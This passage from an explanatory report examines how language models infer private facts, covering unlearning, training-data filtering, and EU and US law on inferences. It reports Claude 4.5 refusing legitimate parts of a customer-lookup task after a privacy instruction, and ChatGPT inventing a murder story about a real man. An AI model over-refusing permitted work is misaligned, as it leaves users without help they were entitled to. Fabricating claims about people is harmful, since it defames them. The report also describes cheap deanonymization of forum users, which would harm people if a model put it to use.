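| Ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Find a specific customer, GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| Find a specific customer, Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

In ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 became much better at protecting people's privacy and only slightly less useful. When the user wanted to find a specific customer, its task score fell by more than half because it also refused legitimate parts of the work. GPT-5 protected people just as well with a much smaller loss of usefulness, so the size of the trade-off depends on the model.

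An instruction to protect privacy can also fail to make a model reveal less, at least if the model is small. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photos for which people had judged how precisely a model should identify the location. A model might properly name a famous landmark but should say little about a private home. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, revealed too much for 44 percent of the photos, and for 42 percent after the researchers added a privacy policy to its instructions. With a version of Llama 3.2, the same policy cut the share of answers that revealed too much from 41 to 24 percent but raised the share that were too vague from 21 to 41 percent.

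Further training worked better, cutting Qwen's excessive answers to 13 percent, though answers that were too vague rose from 9 to 23 percent. The researchers also found that they could predict the appropriate level of detail from Qwen's internal activity before it answered, and these predictions were right more often than its answers (58 percent against 47). The model therefore already contained some of the information needed for a more discreet answer but didn't fully use it.

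Refusals are of limited use against a determined attacker. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about them because each stage of their method looks harmless on its own. A recruiter or a moderator might also ask a model to summarize someone's posts or compare two profiles. A company also can't enforce refusals once it has released a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computer and train it to comply. Lermen and colleagues also suggest that websites make it harder to download users' posts in bulk, which would slow an attacker down whichever model they use.

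## Facts removed from the data and inferred anyway, 2009 to 2026

A developer that doesn't want to rely on refusals could try to keep a private fact out of the model by deleting every statement of it from the training data. Early evidence from genetics suggests that this may not be enough.

In 2007 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, made his own genome public. He withheld one gene, APOE, because one version of it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and he didn't want to know whether he had it. Nyholt and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that anyone could still infer his version from the DNA on either side of the gap. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so certain letters near APOE usually come with certain versions of the gene. Anyone could look up which letters go with which version in other people, then check those letters in Watson's genome.

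Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 percent of copies of the gene are the risky version. A certain letter appears next to 90 percent of the risky copies and 5 percent of the others. Seeing that letter raises the chance that a copy is risky from 15 to 76 percent, and other nearby letters can add to the evidence. This is imputation, and like the hook-turn inference, it works by combining a clue from the person with a pattern from everyone else.

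The remedy was to remove about two million letters around the gene from the published genome. Almost all of them were harmless in themselves.

### Five hidden cities

Treutlein and colleagues asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a language model can fill a similar gap in its training data. In their City 50337 experiment, a model learned only distances and later named the city as Paris.

In principle, a few distances are enough to locate a city. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. No single statement contains the answer, and combining many distances was useful because they were noisy.

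The researchers hid five cities in this way: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They replaced each city's name with a random number and made 5,045 training examples for it, which gave its distance or compass direction from known cities. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on such data, with different numbers and wording for each copy, then asked the models questions without including any of the distances in the prompt. On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. When the models had to pick a common local food from a list that included foods from neighboring countries, they assigned a 57 percent probability to the right one.

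A model might say "Paris" because it is a famous city, or because training had made the model favor the five answers. As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the models said "Paris" when asked about a randomly chosen hidden place. A model that always named one of the five cities without knowing which was which would be right 20 percent of the time, and its baseline would also be 20 percent. The models consistently beat the baseline.

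The researchers also put up to 200 training examples into the prompt, without letting GPT-3.5 write out any reasoning, and it did no better than the baseline on the city questions. This suggests the trained models worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked. If so, nobody could have caught the inference by reading the training data or the model's answers up to that point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because the researchers picked tasks to show what training could do, and a model that can reason in writing might solve the puzzle easily.

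### Coins, formulas and sums

The other four tasks show how much the result depends on what is hidden.

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the models had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers differed in the right direction |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 named formulas | The formulas | Could write out most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones |
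| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two formulas with no names | Which two formulas | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden variables were odd or even | Whether each variable was 0 or 1 | 80 percent probability on the right value |

In the coin task, it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models were bad at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin gave "80 percent" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 percent coin did. In 22 of 24 cases, this difference was enough to tell which coin a model had been trained on.

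The mixture task is probably the closest to ordinary data. In the city task, all 5,045 examples about Paris used the same label, so the model could connect its conclusions to that label. The mixture task had no labels, and models performed poorly on it. In ordinary data, clues about a person may be spread across a full name, a nickname and two usernames, among billions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

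That conclusion is less reassuring for later models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Its average error in predicting distances from faraway cities was about 180 kilometers, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. The two models may differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence about scale. A similar result with Llama 3 covered only the parity task. Nobody seems to have repeated the city experiment with different-sized models from a single family.

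### From a description to a name

Later studies found related abilities, mostly in what models infer about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained models to pick the risky option in a series of choices. The models then described themselves as risky, although no training example had called them that. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another study, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names also acted in other ways as if it were living in that century.

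An experiment in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) is closer to identifying a person. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for something, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl prefers words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one of the three styles, as if it had written the replies itself, and asked for its name.

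After seeing German replies, GPT-4o named Pangolin more often than it named the others, and more often than it did without the replies. It mostly failed with the other two, and named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowels than it did without them. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, struggled with all three. This is a modest ability, because replying in German is a very conspicuous habit. But the task has the same structure as identifying an anonymous writer, since the model gets a description of someone during training and an unsigned sample in the prompt, and has to connect them.

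*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments on five language models, that the same mechanism for connecting facts produces both correct and false deductions, depending on whether the things the model associates are causally related. In a made-up example, a model learns that several people live in Lyon, speak French and keep bees. If it then learns that Ines lives in Lyon, it may conclude that she speaks French, which is likely, and that she keeps bees, which isn't. Deleting the true facts about her language and hobbies from the data wouldn't stop either conclusion.

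### Deleting facts from ordinary text

All of these experiments used data that the researchers wrote for the purpose. Other researchers have removed facts from ordinary text, where the remaining information was not written for an experiment.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on Persian text after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and the person's birthplace. The model still got many of these facts right in Persian. It may have known them from English, or the remaining Persian text may have contained enough hints. As with Watson's gene, the researchers had to remove the surrounding information too. When they removed text about the subject of each fact more broadly, which took out 8.5 percent of the Persian data, the model did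 worse. To check that the smaller dataset wasn't the cause, they also tried removing a similar amount of text at random while leaving the evidence for the facts in place.

*Under the Influence* (2026) compared small models trained with and without the text that supported a set of facts, testing them on 7,731 facts. Without that text, the model trained on Wikipedia lost only 261 of them, and a model trained on another collection lost only 52. These results are less dramatic than they look, because the full Wikipedia model scored just 13.4 percent and so had few correct answers to lose. The test was also multiple choice, and the filtered model got some questions right that the full model got wrong. Many of the correct answers that survived the deletion may have been lucky guesses.

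*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) sorts such cases by removing an article, retraining the model, and comparing the probability the new model gives to the correct answer with the probability it gives to plausible wrong ones. If the correct answer is still more probable, the paper classifies it as an "inferred fact". The model may have worked it out from general knowledge or picked it up from a similar article. In the invented hospital notes, the breast cancer patient's sex would be an inferred fact, but Marta Lind's address would not.

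### Who is Camila's child?

Retraining a large model after every deletion request is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to remove specific information. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted statement to make it less probable.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a fact is really gone if others still imply it. Their example is a model that has learned three facts about an invented family:

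- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

If the developer removes only the first, anyone who gets the other two from the model can deduce it. "Deep unlearning" requires removing enough other facts that the deduction no longer works. Here it would be enough to remove either the marriage or Wyatt's father. (In a real family the deduction could be wrong, because Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.)

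The researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others, and trained four models on the facts. Then they used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, and scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. To stop a model from deducing a relationship, a method may have to remove other facts too, and more than one set of removals may be enough. Recall is the share of such a set that the method removed, calculated for the set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model kept.

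Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much damage. Blocking the deductions that led to it was far harder, since that could mean removing more than ten facts. When the researchers required recall of at least 80 percent, even the best method for each model kept only 62 to 77 percent of the other facts about the 100 people, a large loss for hiding one relationship. The 80 percent standard is also lenient, because under the paper's definition at least one route to the target stays open unless recall reaches 100 percent.

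The study measured which facts remained, not whether the models made the deductions themselves. This approach makes sense if the concern is that a person could question the model and make the last deduction alone. The models were small by current standards, and the two larger ones generally did better than the two smaller.

To hide who Camila's child is, the developer has to make the model forget who her husband is or who her son's father is, and those are also facts about Xavier and Wyatt. McSherry had raised the same problem with relatives' genomes, questioning whether one person may suppress another's data to keep a secret.

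Work in 2026 has mostly made the tests stricter. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that two common unlearning benchmarks do not test whether a model can rebuild the deleted fact from related knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also requires the fact to stay hidden when someone actively tries to recover it. This matters because unlearning often hides knowledge without destroying it, and a little further training can bring it back.

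### Removing a whole subject

Filtering the data before training has a longer-lasting effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless test case and tried to train models that were capable in biology but not in medicine. Some filters dropped whole documents, and others picked out individual medical words and phrases.

The filtering worked well. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On subjects outside biology and medicine, they did about as well as models trained without filtering. One model's output wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. An unfiltered model needed only a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained on data filtered by word or phrase. When the data was filtered by document, it needed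 about a 30th.

The difference probably comes from medical remarks in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford mention an earlier example in GPT-2, which was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases quoted in them.

The medical filter removed the fact and related facts together, leaving little to infer from, so its success is consistent with the city experiment. A developer can do that for a subject it is willing to lose entirely, but it is harder for one fact about one person, because the clues may be in documents about the person's street, employer or family. Rathi and Radford also warn that more capable models might learn a filtered subject from the few examples that slip through, or from examples in the prompt.

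Filtering is also fairly hard to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made this harder in *DETER*, again using medicine, by periodically running training in reverse on medical text while the model learned everything else. Bringing a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one would then take more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering a fact out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when someone supplies it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered a sensitive area of biology out of the training data and then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about it. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also got a passage containing the answer. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but did well on the open-book version. The passage made the answer obvious,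 so this tested reading more than inference. Still, it shows that a product with web search can supply what the developer removed. Additional training that disrupts how a model processes the subject blocked the open-book answers, but further training undid this.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the names of all people, places and events with placeholders, both in the training data and in each prompt. A program then puts the real names back into the answer. Such a model should know nothing about Marta Lind. It should also be unable to locate the writer who complained about hook turns, because it would never have learned that Melbourne has them. Nor could it tell a tourist what to see in Melbourne unless someone supplied a guidebook. It could presumably still infer that someone who asks for sick leave is ill, since that inference requires no names.

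### What "does not know" can promise

Suppose Marta asks a developer to make its model forget that she lives at 48 Alder Court. The developer deletes every document that gives her address and trains a new model. The remaining data still includes a list of allotment holders that gives her brother Jonas's address as 50 Alder Court, the last house on its side of the street, and a newspaper story about a flood that mentions Marta lives next door to him.

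The developer might now make any of several similar-sounding claims, but each leaves a way to work out the address even if it is true. The last claim in the table would be true only if the developer had also removed the allotment list from the training data.

| What the developer says | How someone could still get the address |
|---|---|
| No training document states Marta's address | The model may have combined the two documents during training |
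| The model does not give the address when asked for it | A user asks where Jonas lives and who lives next door, then works out the rest |
| Nobody can deduce the address from what the model has retained | The product finds the allotment list by searching, or a user pastes it into the prompt |

The developer can check the first statement by searching the data, although the search may miss unusual wordings and other languages. Checking the second takes many questions in many forms. The models in the city experiment had mostly inferred where City 50337 was, yet they gave a wrong answer or none 44 percent of the time, so a tester who asked once could easily have concluded that the model had not inferred the location. Checking the third requires finding every set of facts from which the address can be inferred, which Wu and colleagues could do only because they had invented the family and written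 the rules.

A still stronger promise would be that the model could not find the address even when given both documents. To keep it, a developer would need a model that can't combine the information in two ordinary sentences. The developer could instead train the model to decline, but the promise would then be about the model's behavior rather than its knowledge.

The claim that "the model does not know where Marta lives" means little unless the developer also states which documents it removed, how it questioned the model, and whether the model could search the web during the test.

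## Who answers in law for an inferred fact, 1979 to 2026

Even if a developer can show which documents it deleted and how it questioned the model afterwards, that doesn't settle who is liable if the model still infers the fact. Long before language models, courts had to decide what people may do with facts they had worked out for themselves, and two fields of law reached nearly opposite answers.

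### A bomb article and a share price

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find all the information in the article. The government replied that it could censor even public information if combining it threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

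In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing an article. He wasn't convinced that everything in it was public, but he also gave weight to the skill of an author who could recognize the relevant facts and make "correct educated guesses". The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them, with no exception for someone who never saw a secret document. On this approach, the author and the publisher are liable because of the information's content, however they got it. No higher court ruled on the injunction, because the government dropped the case that September after other publications printed similar material.

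US insider-trading law depends much more on how someone got the information. An analyst may talk to a company's suppliers, count the cars outside its stores, add some minor remarks by its managers, and conclude that profits are about to collapse. The analyst can generally trade on that conclusion, even though it would move the share price and nobody outside the company knows it. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted it in 2000, in rules that stop companies from giving important news to favored investors. The rules let a company give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if it is the last piece the analyst needs to reach the conclusion. The analyst risks liability if one of the pieces was itself important and secret, and came from an insider who breached a duty by revealing it.

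The Melbourne answer is lawful under the analyst's rule, because the comment was public and nobody broke a confidence. It could be unlawful under the bomb rule if the law protected people's home cities as strictly as it protects weapon designs. European privacy law is closer to the bomb rule, since it covers information about people wherever it comes from.

### Inference as a test of anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it did not come from that person. Most duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. The regulation does not cover anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to argue that their data are anonymous.

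The main guidance on that question is older than the GDPR. *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, lists three risks that effective anonymization has to prevent: singling out a person's record, linking two records about the same person, and inference. The group defined inference as deducing the value of an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes.

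This definition of inference is narrower than Dalenius's but still broad. It would surely include the 94 percent guess about the incomes of the invented town's bus drivers and teachers, which European statistical agencies would tolerate. *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014* (El Emam and Álvarez, 2015) questioned whether the regulators' recommendations were practical and consistent with the best methods of disclosure control.

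The regulators' own example of anonymous data is a statistic showing that a route has 160 percent more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays. That statistic is also weak evidence of when a particular passenger travels, so the regulators can't have meant to ban every inference. But they gave no figure for "significant".

The approach has since become more flexible. In slides about AI models, the EDPB Secretariat (2025) gives two options, applying the three criteria or fully analysing the risk of identification. A publisher whose data allow some inferences could therefore still try to show that the data are anonymous.

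If anonymization fails, the publisher remains liable as a controller. Under the 2014 opinion, recipients may also become liable if they combine anonymized data with other information. A company that bought harmless-looking travel records and used a model to identify the travelers would have to comply with data protection law from then on.

### A spouse's name and a prescription

The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing sensitive traits such as political opinions, health and sexual orientation. A controller may use such data only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal the trait only indirectly.

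Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including details of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of this online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can usually tell from it whether the official is gay or straight. The court held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction". It reasoned that the extra protection for sensitive data would otherwise lose much of its effect.

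Nobody had to show that a reader had made the deduction. The publisher had to justify publishing the clue, whereas a rule aimed at inference alone would have applied only to the person who drew the conclusion. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis advised companies in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, and that they should also check for proxies.

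The court did not decide how long the chain of deduction can be. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* compares two examples. In the first, Mr. Jones is married to Mr. Smith. In the second, Mr. Jones lives with Mr. Smith and a married woman and once gave money to an LGBT charity, which supports only a guess about his sexual orientation.

Later rulings widened the category. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that the ban on using sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024 it held that an online pharmacy order for medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. The judges accepted "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer, without setting a minimum.

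Read literally, these rulings could cover most of the Facebook likes that Kosinski and colleagues studied, because a model can combine many weak clues. A company that trains a model on public posts could hardly remove every such clue. According to PYMNTS, a leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reforms would have limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. The Commission left that change out of its final proposal.

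The EU has banned a few kinds of inference. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Both the company that supplies such a system and the organization that uses it can be liable. The ban doesn't cover a model that infers the same traits from written comments, because comments are not biometric data.

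### Does a language model contain personal data?

If a model's weights are personal data, people could demand that the developer correct or erase what the weights hold about them. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that they can't. It explains that a model breaks text into fragments and stores only how likely one is to follow another. In its example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments is about anybody.

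The regulator knew that researchers had extracted training data from models. It argued that a plausible answer may match the training data by coincidence, and that extraction takes so much skill, time and access to the original data that the law can disregard it.

Coincidence can't explain why a model produces someone's phone number word for word, though the point about coincidence is otherwise sound. The argument from fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary document, which a computer stores as small pieces that mean nothing on their own. The test should be whether someone can get the information back. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). It would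 decide the question from the standpoint of the people who write the prompts and see the answers, so the same weights could be personal data for one user and not for another.

In Hamburg's view, people can still demand access, correction or erasure for a product's inputs and outputs, and these demands go to the company that provides or deploys the product. The developer, not the deployer, is liable for training a model on unlawfully obtained data. This arrangement is fairly sensible for a fact that was never in the training data, because there is no stored fact to erase and the harm comes from the answer.

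In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the Article 29 Working Party, rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data went into developing the model
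- that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by asking questions.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case.

Both conditions concern people whose data the developer used. A model that memorized nothing might therefore pass the test even if it could infer the home city of any stranger who mentions a hook turn. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *AI development meets GDPR*, notes that regulators should read the test in light of the 2014 opinion, which would extend it to inference. Even then, it would most naturally cover inferences about people in the training data, such as the extra 3 points of accuracy in the warfarin study.

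The Board also divided responsibility differently from Hamburg. If a model retains personal data that its developer used unlawfully, another company that deploys it should first check how the developer built it, and check more thoroughly when the deployment is riskier. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful. But the GDPR still applies to personal data that the deployer collects while running the product, which would include a forum comment that someone pastes into a prompt.

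### A stranger in Athens

Suppose the forum user who remembered the ancient ruins still lives in Athens, and a stranger pastes the user's comments into a chatbot and asks where the user lives. Several parties contribute to the answer, and the GDPR treats them differently.

A stranger who asks a model about someone may have no duties under data protection law, which exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes, though a stalker could still be guilty of other offenses. The exemption doesn't cover a landlord or an employer who asks the same question for business. A company that decides what to ask and pays for access to someone else's model is normally the controller, and the model's provider often acts on the company's instructions.

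The company running a consumer chatbot can't rely on the stranger's exemption, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal use. It would probably have to justify handling the comments and producing the answer. The developer is in a stronger position if it only published the weights. If the model is anonymous and the stranger runs it at home, perhaps nobody has a duty under the GDPR for the guess.

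When several controllers are responsible for harm caused by the same use of data, the GDPR lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them. A controller that pays can then recover the others' shares from them. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, but the victim must still find at least one controller that broke the law.

All of this assumes that the comments are personal data, although they carry only a pseudonym. The CJEU considered a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that people's opinions are information about them, but that coded comments aren't automatically personal data for everyone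 who receives them. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the writers. The SRB could identify them, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

Under this test, the law applies more widely as identification gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' agent can identify two-thirds of the people in a favorable sample for a few dollars each, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it has no reasonable means of identifying a forum user who posts often. The company could make that claim more easily about someone who has posted twice.

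### The definition in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, summarizes them:

- Information isn't personal data for everyone merely because somebody can identify the person.
- It isn't personal data for an organization that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
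- It doesn't become personal data for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that none of this is new because it restates CJEU case law. That is broadly right about the first two sentences, but the third is harder to reconcile with a 2023 ruling on vehicle identification numbers. The CJEU said there that data can become personal, indirectly, for a company that passes them to someone able to identify the owner. If the third sentence took effect, a company that couldn't identify the writers of a set of comments could pass them to one with a powerful model and still treat them as non-personal itself.

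The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states agreed with the critics, and the Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymized data. It would also allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards.

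The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations could begin. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. On November 17, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned, so the original definition continues to apply.

### Inferences under American state law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that this right covers inferences a business makes itself. Under that opinion, a business can't refuse to show a customer its guess about their income on the grounds that the customer never supplied it.

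The inference counts only if the business drew it from a kind of information listed in the law and uses it to build a profile of the person. Working out a full postal code to deliver a parcel doesn't count if the business makes no other use of it. Inferences from public records do count, even though the records themselves are exempt. The business doesn't have to reveal the formula it used if the formula is a trade secret.

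The duty falls on the business that holds the inference. If a chatbot helps Alice write a sick-leave email and the company stores a note that she is probably ill, the company may have to show her the note. The law applies less clearly to a one-off guess about a stranger's city, because the company may not keep the guess or build a profile. The right to delete is also weaker than the right to see, because it covers only information collected from the consumer, and a business generates its inferences itself.

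Later rules go further.

| Rule | Inferences covered | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's privacy rules (2023) | Those used to indicate traits such as race, religion, health or sexual orientation, which generally need consent | The company that decides how to use the data |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Health information derived from other data, including by machine learning | The business handling the data, which consumers can sue |
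| California's privacy regulations (in force 2026) | Certain inferences about workers, students and applicants under systematic observation, which require a risk assessment | The business observing them |

California also disagreed with Hamburg about what a model contains. Under a 2024 amendment known as AB 1008, personal information can exist in an AI system that is "capable of outputting" it. That phrase covers a model that has memorized an address. Read literally, it could also cover a model that hasn't memorized the address but can infer it, because the same law treats some inferences as personal information.

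### A right to reasonable inferences

The rules so far mostly let people see inferences or require a justification for using sensitive data. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that people also need a way to challenge the reasoning. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because European law gives people less control over them than over data they supply. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for instance, the CJEU held that applicants could see the facts in their files but had no right under data protection law to the legal analysis. In 2017 the court read the law more broadly and treated an examiner's comments as a candidate's personal data, though it didn't let candidates correct wrong exam answers afterwards.

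Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that nobody can easily verify although they affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a controller would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

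The person could then challenge the inference afterwards.

The proposal works well for the case of the landlord who predicts applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. He would fail at the first step, however accurate his formula was. The proposal also addresses a weakness of using accuracy as the standard, which is that a more accurate formula would make his conduct worse.

It suits a chatbot less well. A bank knows in advance that it will infer whether customers can repay a loan, but a chatbot's developer doesn't know which of a billion questions will lead to a guess about somebody's health. The developer could explain and test how the model handles such questions in general, but a requirement to do so would be closer to a product safety rule than to an individual right.

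Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that giving people control over their own data can't protect them from predictions built from other people's data. People also can't challenge a company's profile of them if they don't know it exists. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognized that companies would invoke trade secrets to resist such challenges. In the United States, a broad right to block inferences would also face a constitutional objection, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech.

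In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender made a decision. After the ruling, whoever produces an inference can be liable alongside whoever acts on it, at least when the inference largely determines the outcome.

### When the inference is false

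Models also make false statements about people. Some are bad inferences and others are inventions with no visible basis, and the person affected often can't tell which. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In 2024, the privacy group noyb used that rule in a complaint against OpenAI to the Austrian regulator, saying that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person.

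A 2025 complaint in Norway was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons. The story was false, but it gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. These details made the story more believable and made it clear that it was about him. Both complaints were against OpenAI, which had trained the model and ran the product, so the regulator did not have to separate the developer's duties from the deployer's in either case.

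American plaintiffs have relied on defamation instead. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, didn't believe it and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm. Under this reasoning, a plaintiff whose employer or neighbor did believe the chatbot might still succeed. A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025. It treated a false claim generated by the chatbot Grok, about the funding of a campaign group, as a claim by Grok's maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, and temporarily barred xAI from repeating it.

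Defamation law doesn't help someone whose secret a model has correctly inferred, because truth is a defense. The usual American claim for disclosing true private facts requires publicity, meaning that the defendant told the public or a large number of people. A chatbot that reveals someone's illness to one colleague probably hasn't done that. If the colleague then posts it online, the colleague might be liable, even though the company whose model inferred the illness might not be.

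## Which privacy goal to set for a model, 2019 to 2026

The law leaves developers a lot of room, so they have to decide for themselves what to protect people from. There are five main goals they could adopt or urge on others:

- Limit memorization. Training on a passage should make the model hardly any likelier to reproduce it.
- Limit what one person's data add. If the developer left out everything that came from one person, the probability of any answer should barely change. This is differential privacy applied to all of a person's data instead of one sequence of text.
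- Limit inference capability. When the model sees clues about someone, its guesses about them should be little better than the baseline.
- Limit behavior. The model should not infer or state private facts about an identifiable person without a good reason, even if it could.
- Limit the clues that others expose. Agencies, websites and other people should publish less from which anyone could infer a private fact.

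Limiting memorization and limiting what one person's data add are different goals when information about someone appears in several places, as with the ten web pages that give Marta Lind's address. The second goal also requires the developer to decide whose data a document contains. Suppose the model worked out her address from a newspaper story about her and a list that names only her brother. Removing either document would prevent the inference, but the list is her brother's data rather than hers.

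### Three cases

Suppose Marta's private phone number appears on one old web page that was in a model's training data. A user types the words before the number on that page, and the model continues with the number. In another case, a stranger pastes the hook-turn comment into a chatbot and asks where the writer lives, and the model answers Melbourne. In a third case, a landlord enters Denise's surname and address, and the model uses census tables to estimate a 75 percent chance that she is Black.

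| Goal | Marta's phone number | The writer's city | Denise's race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit memorization | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Limit what one person's data add | Breach | No breach | No breach on a large block |
| Limit inference capability | No breach | Breach | Breach |
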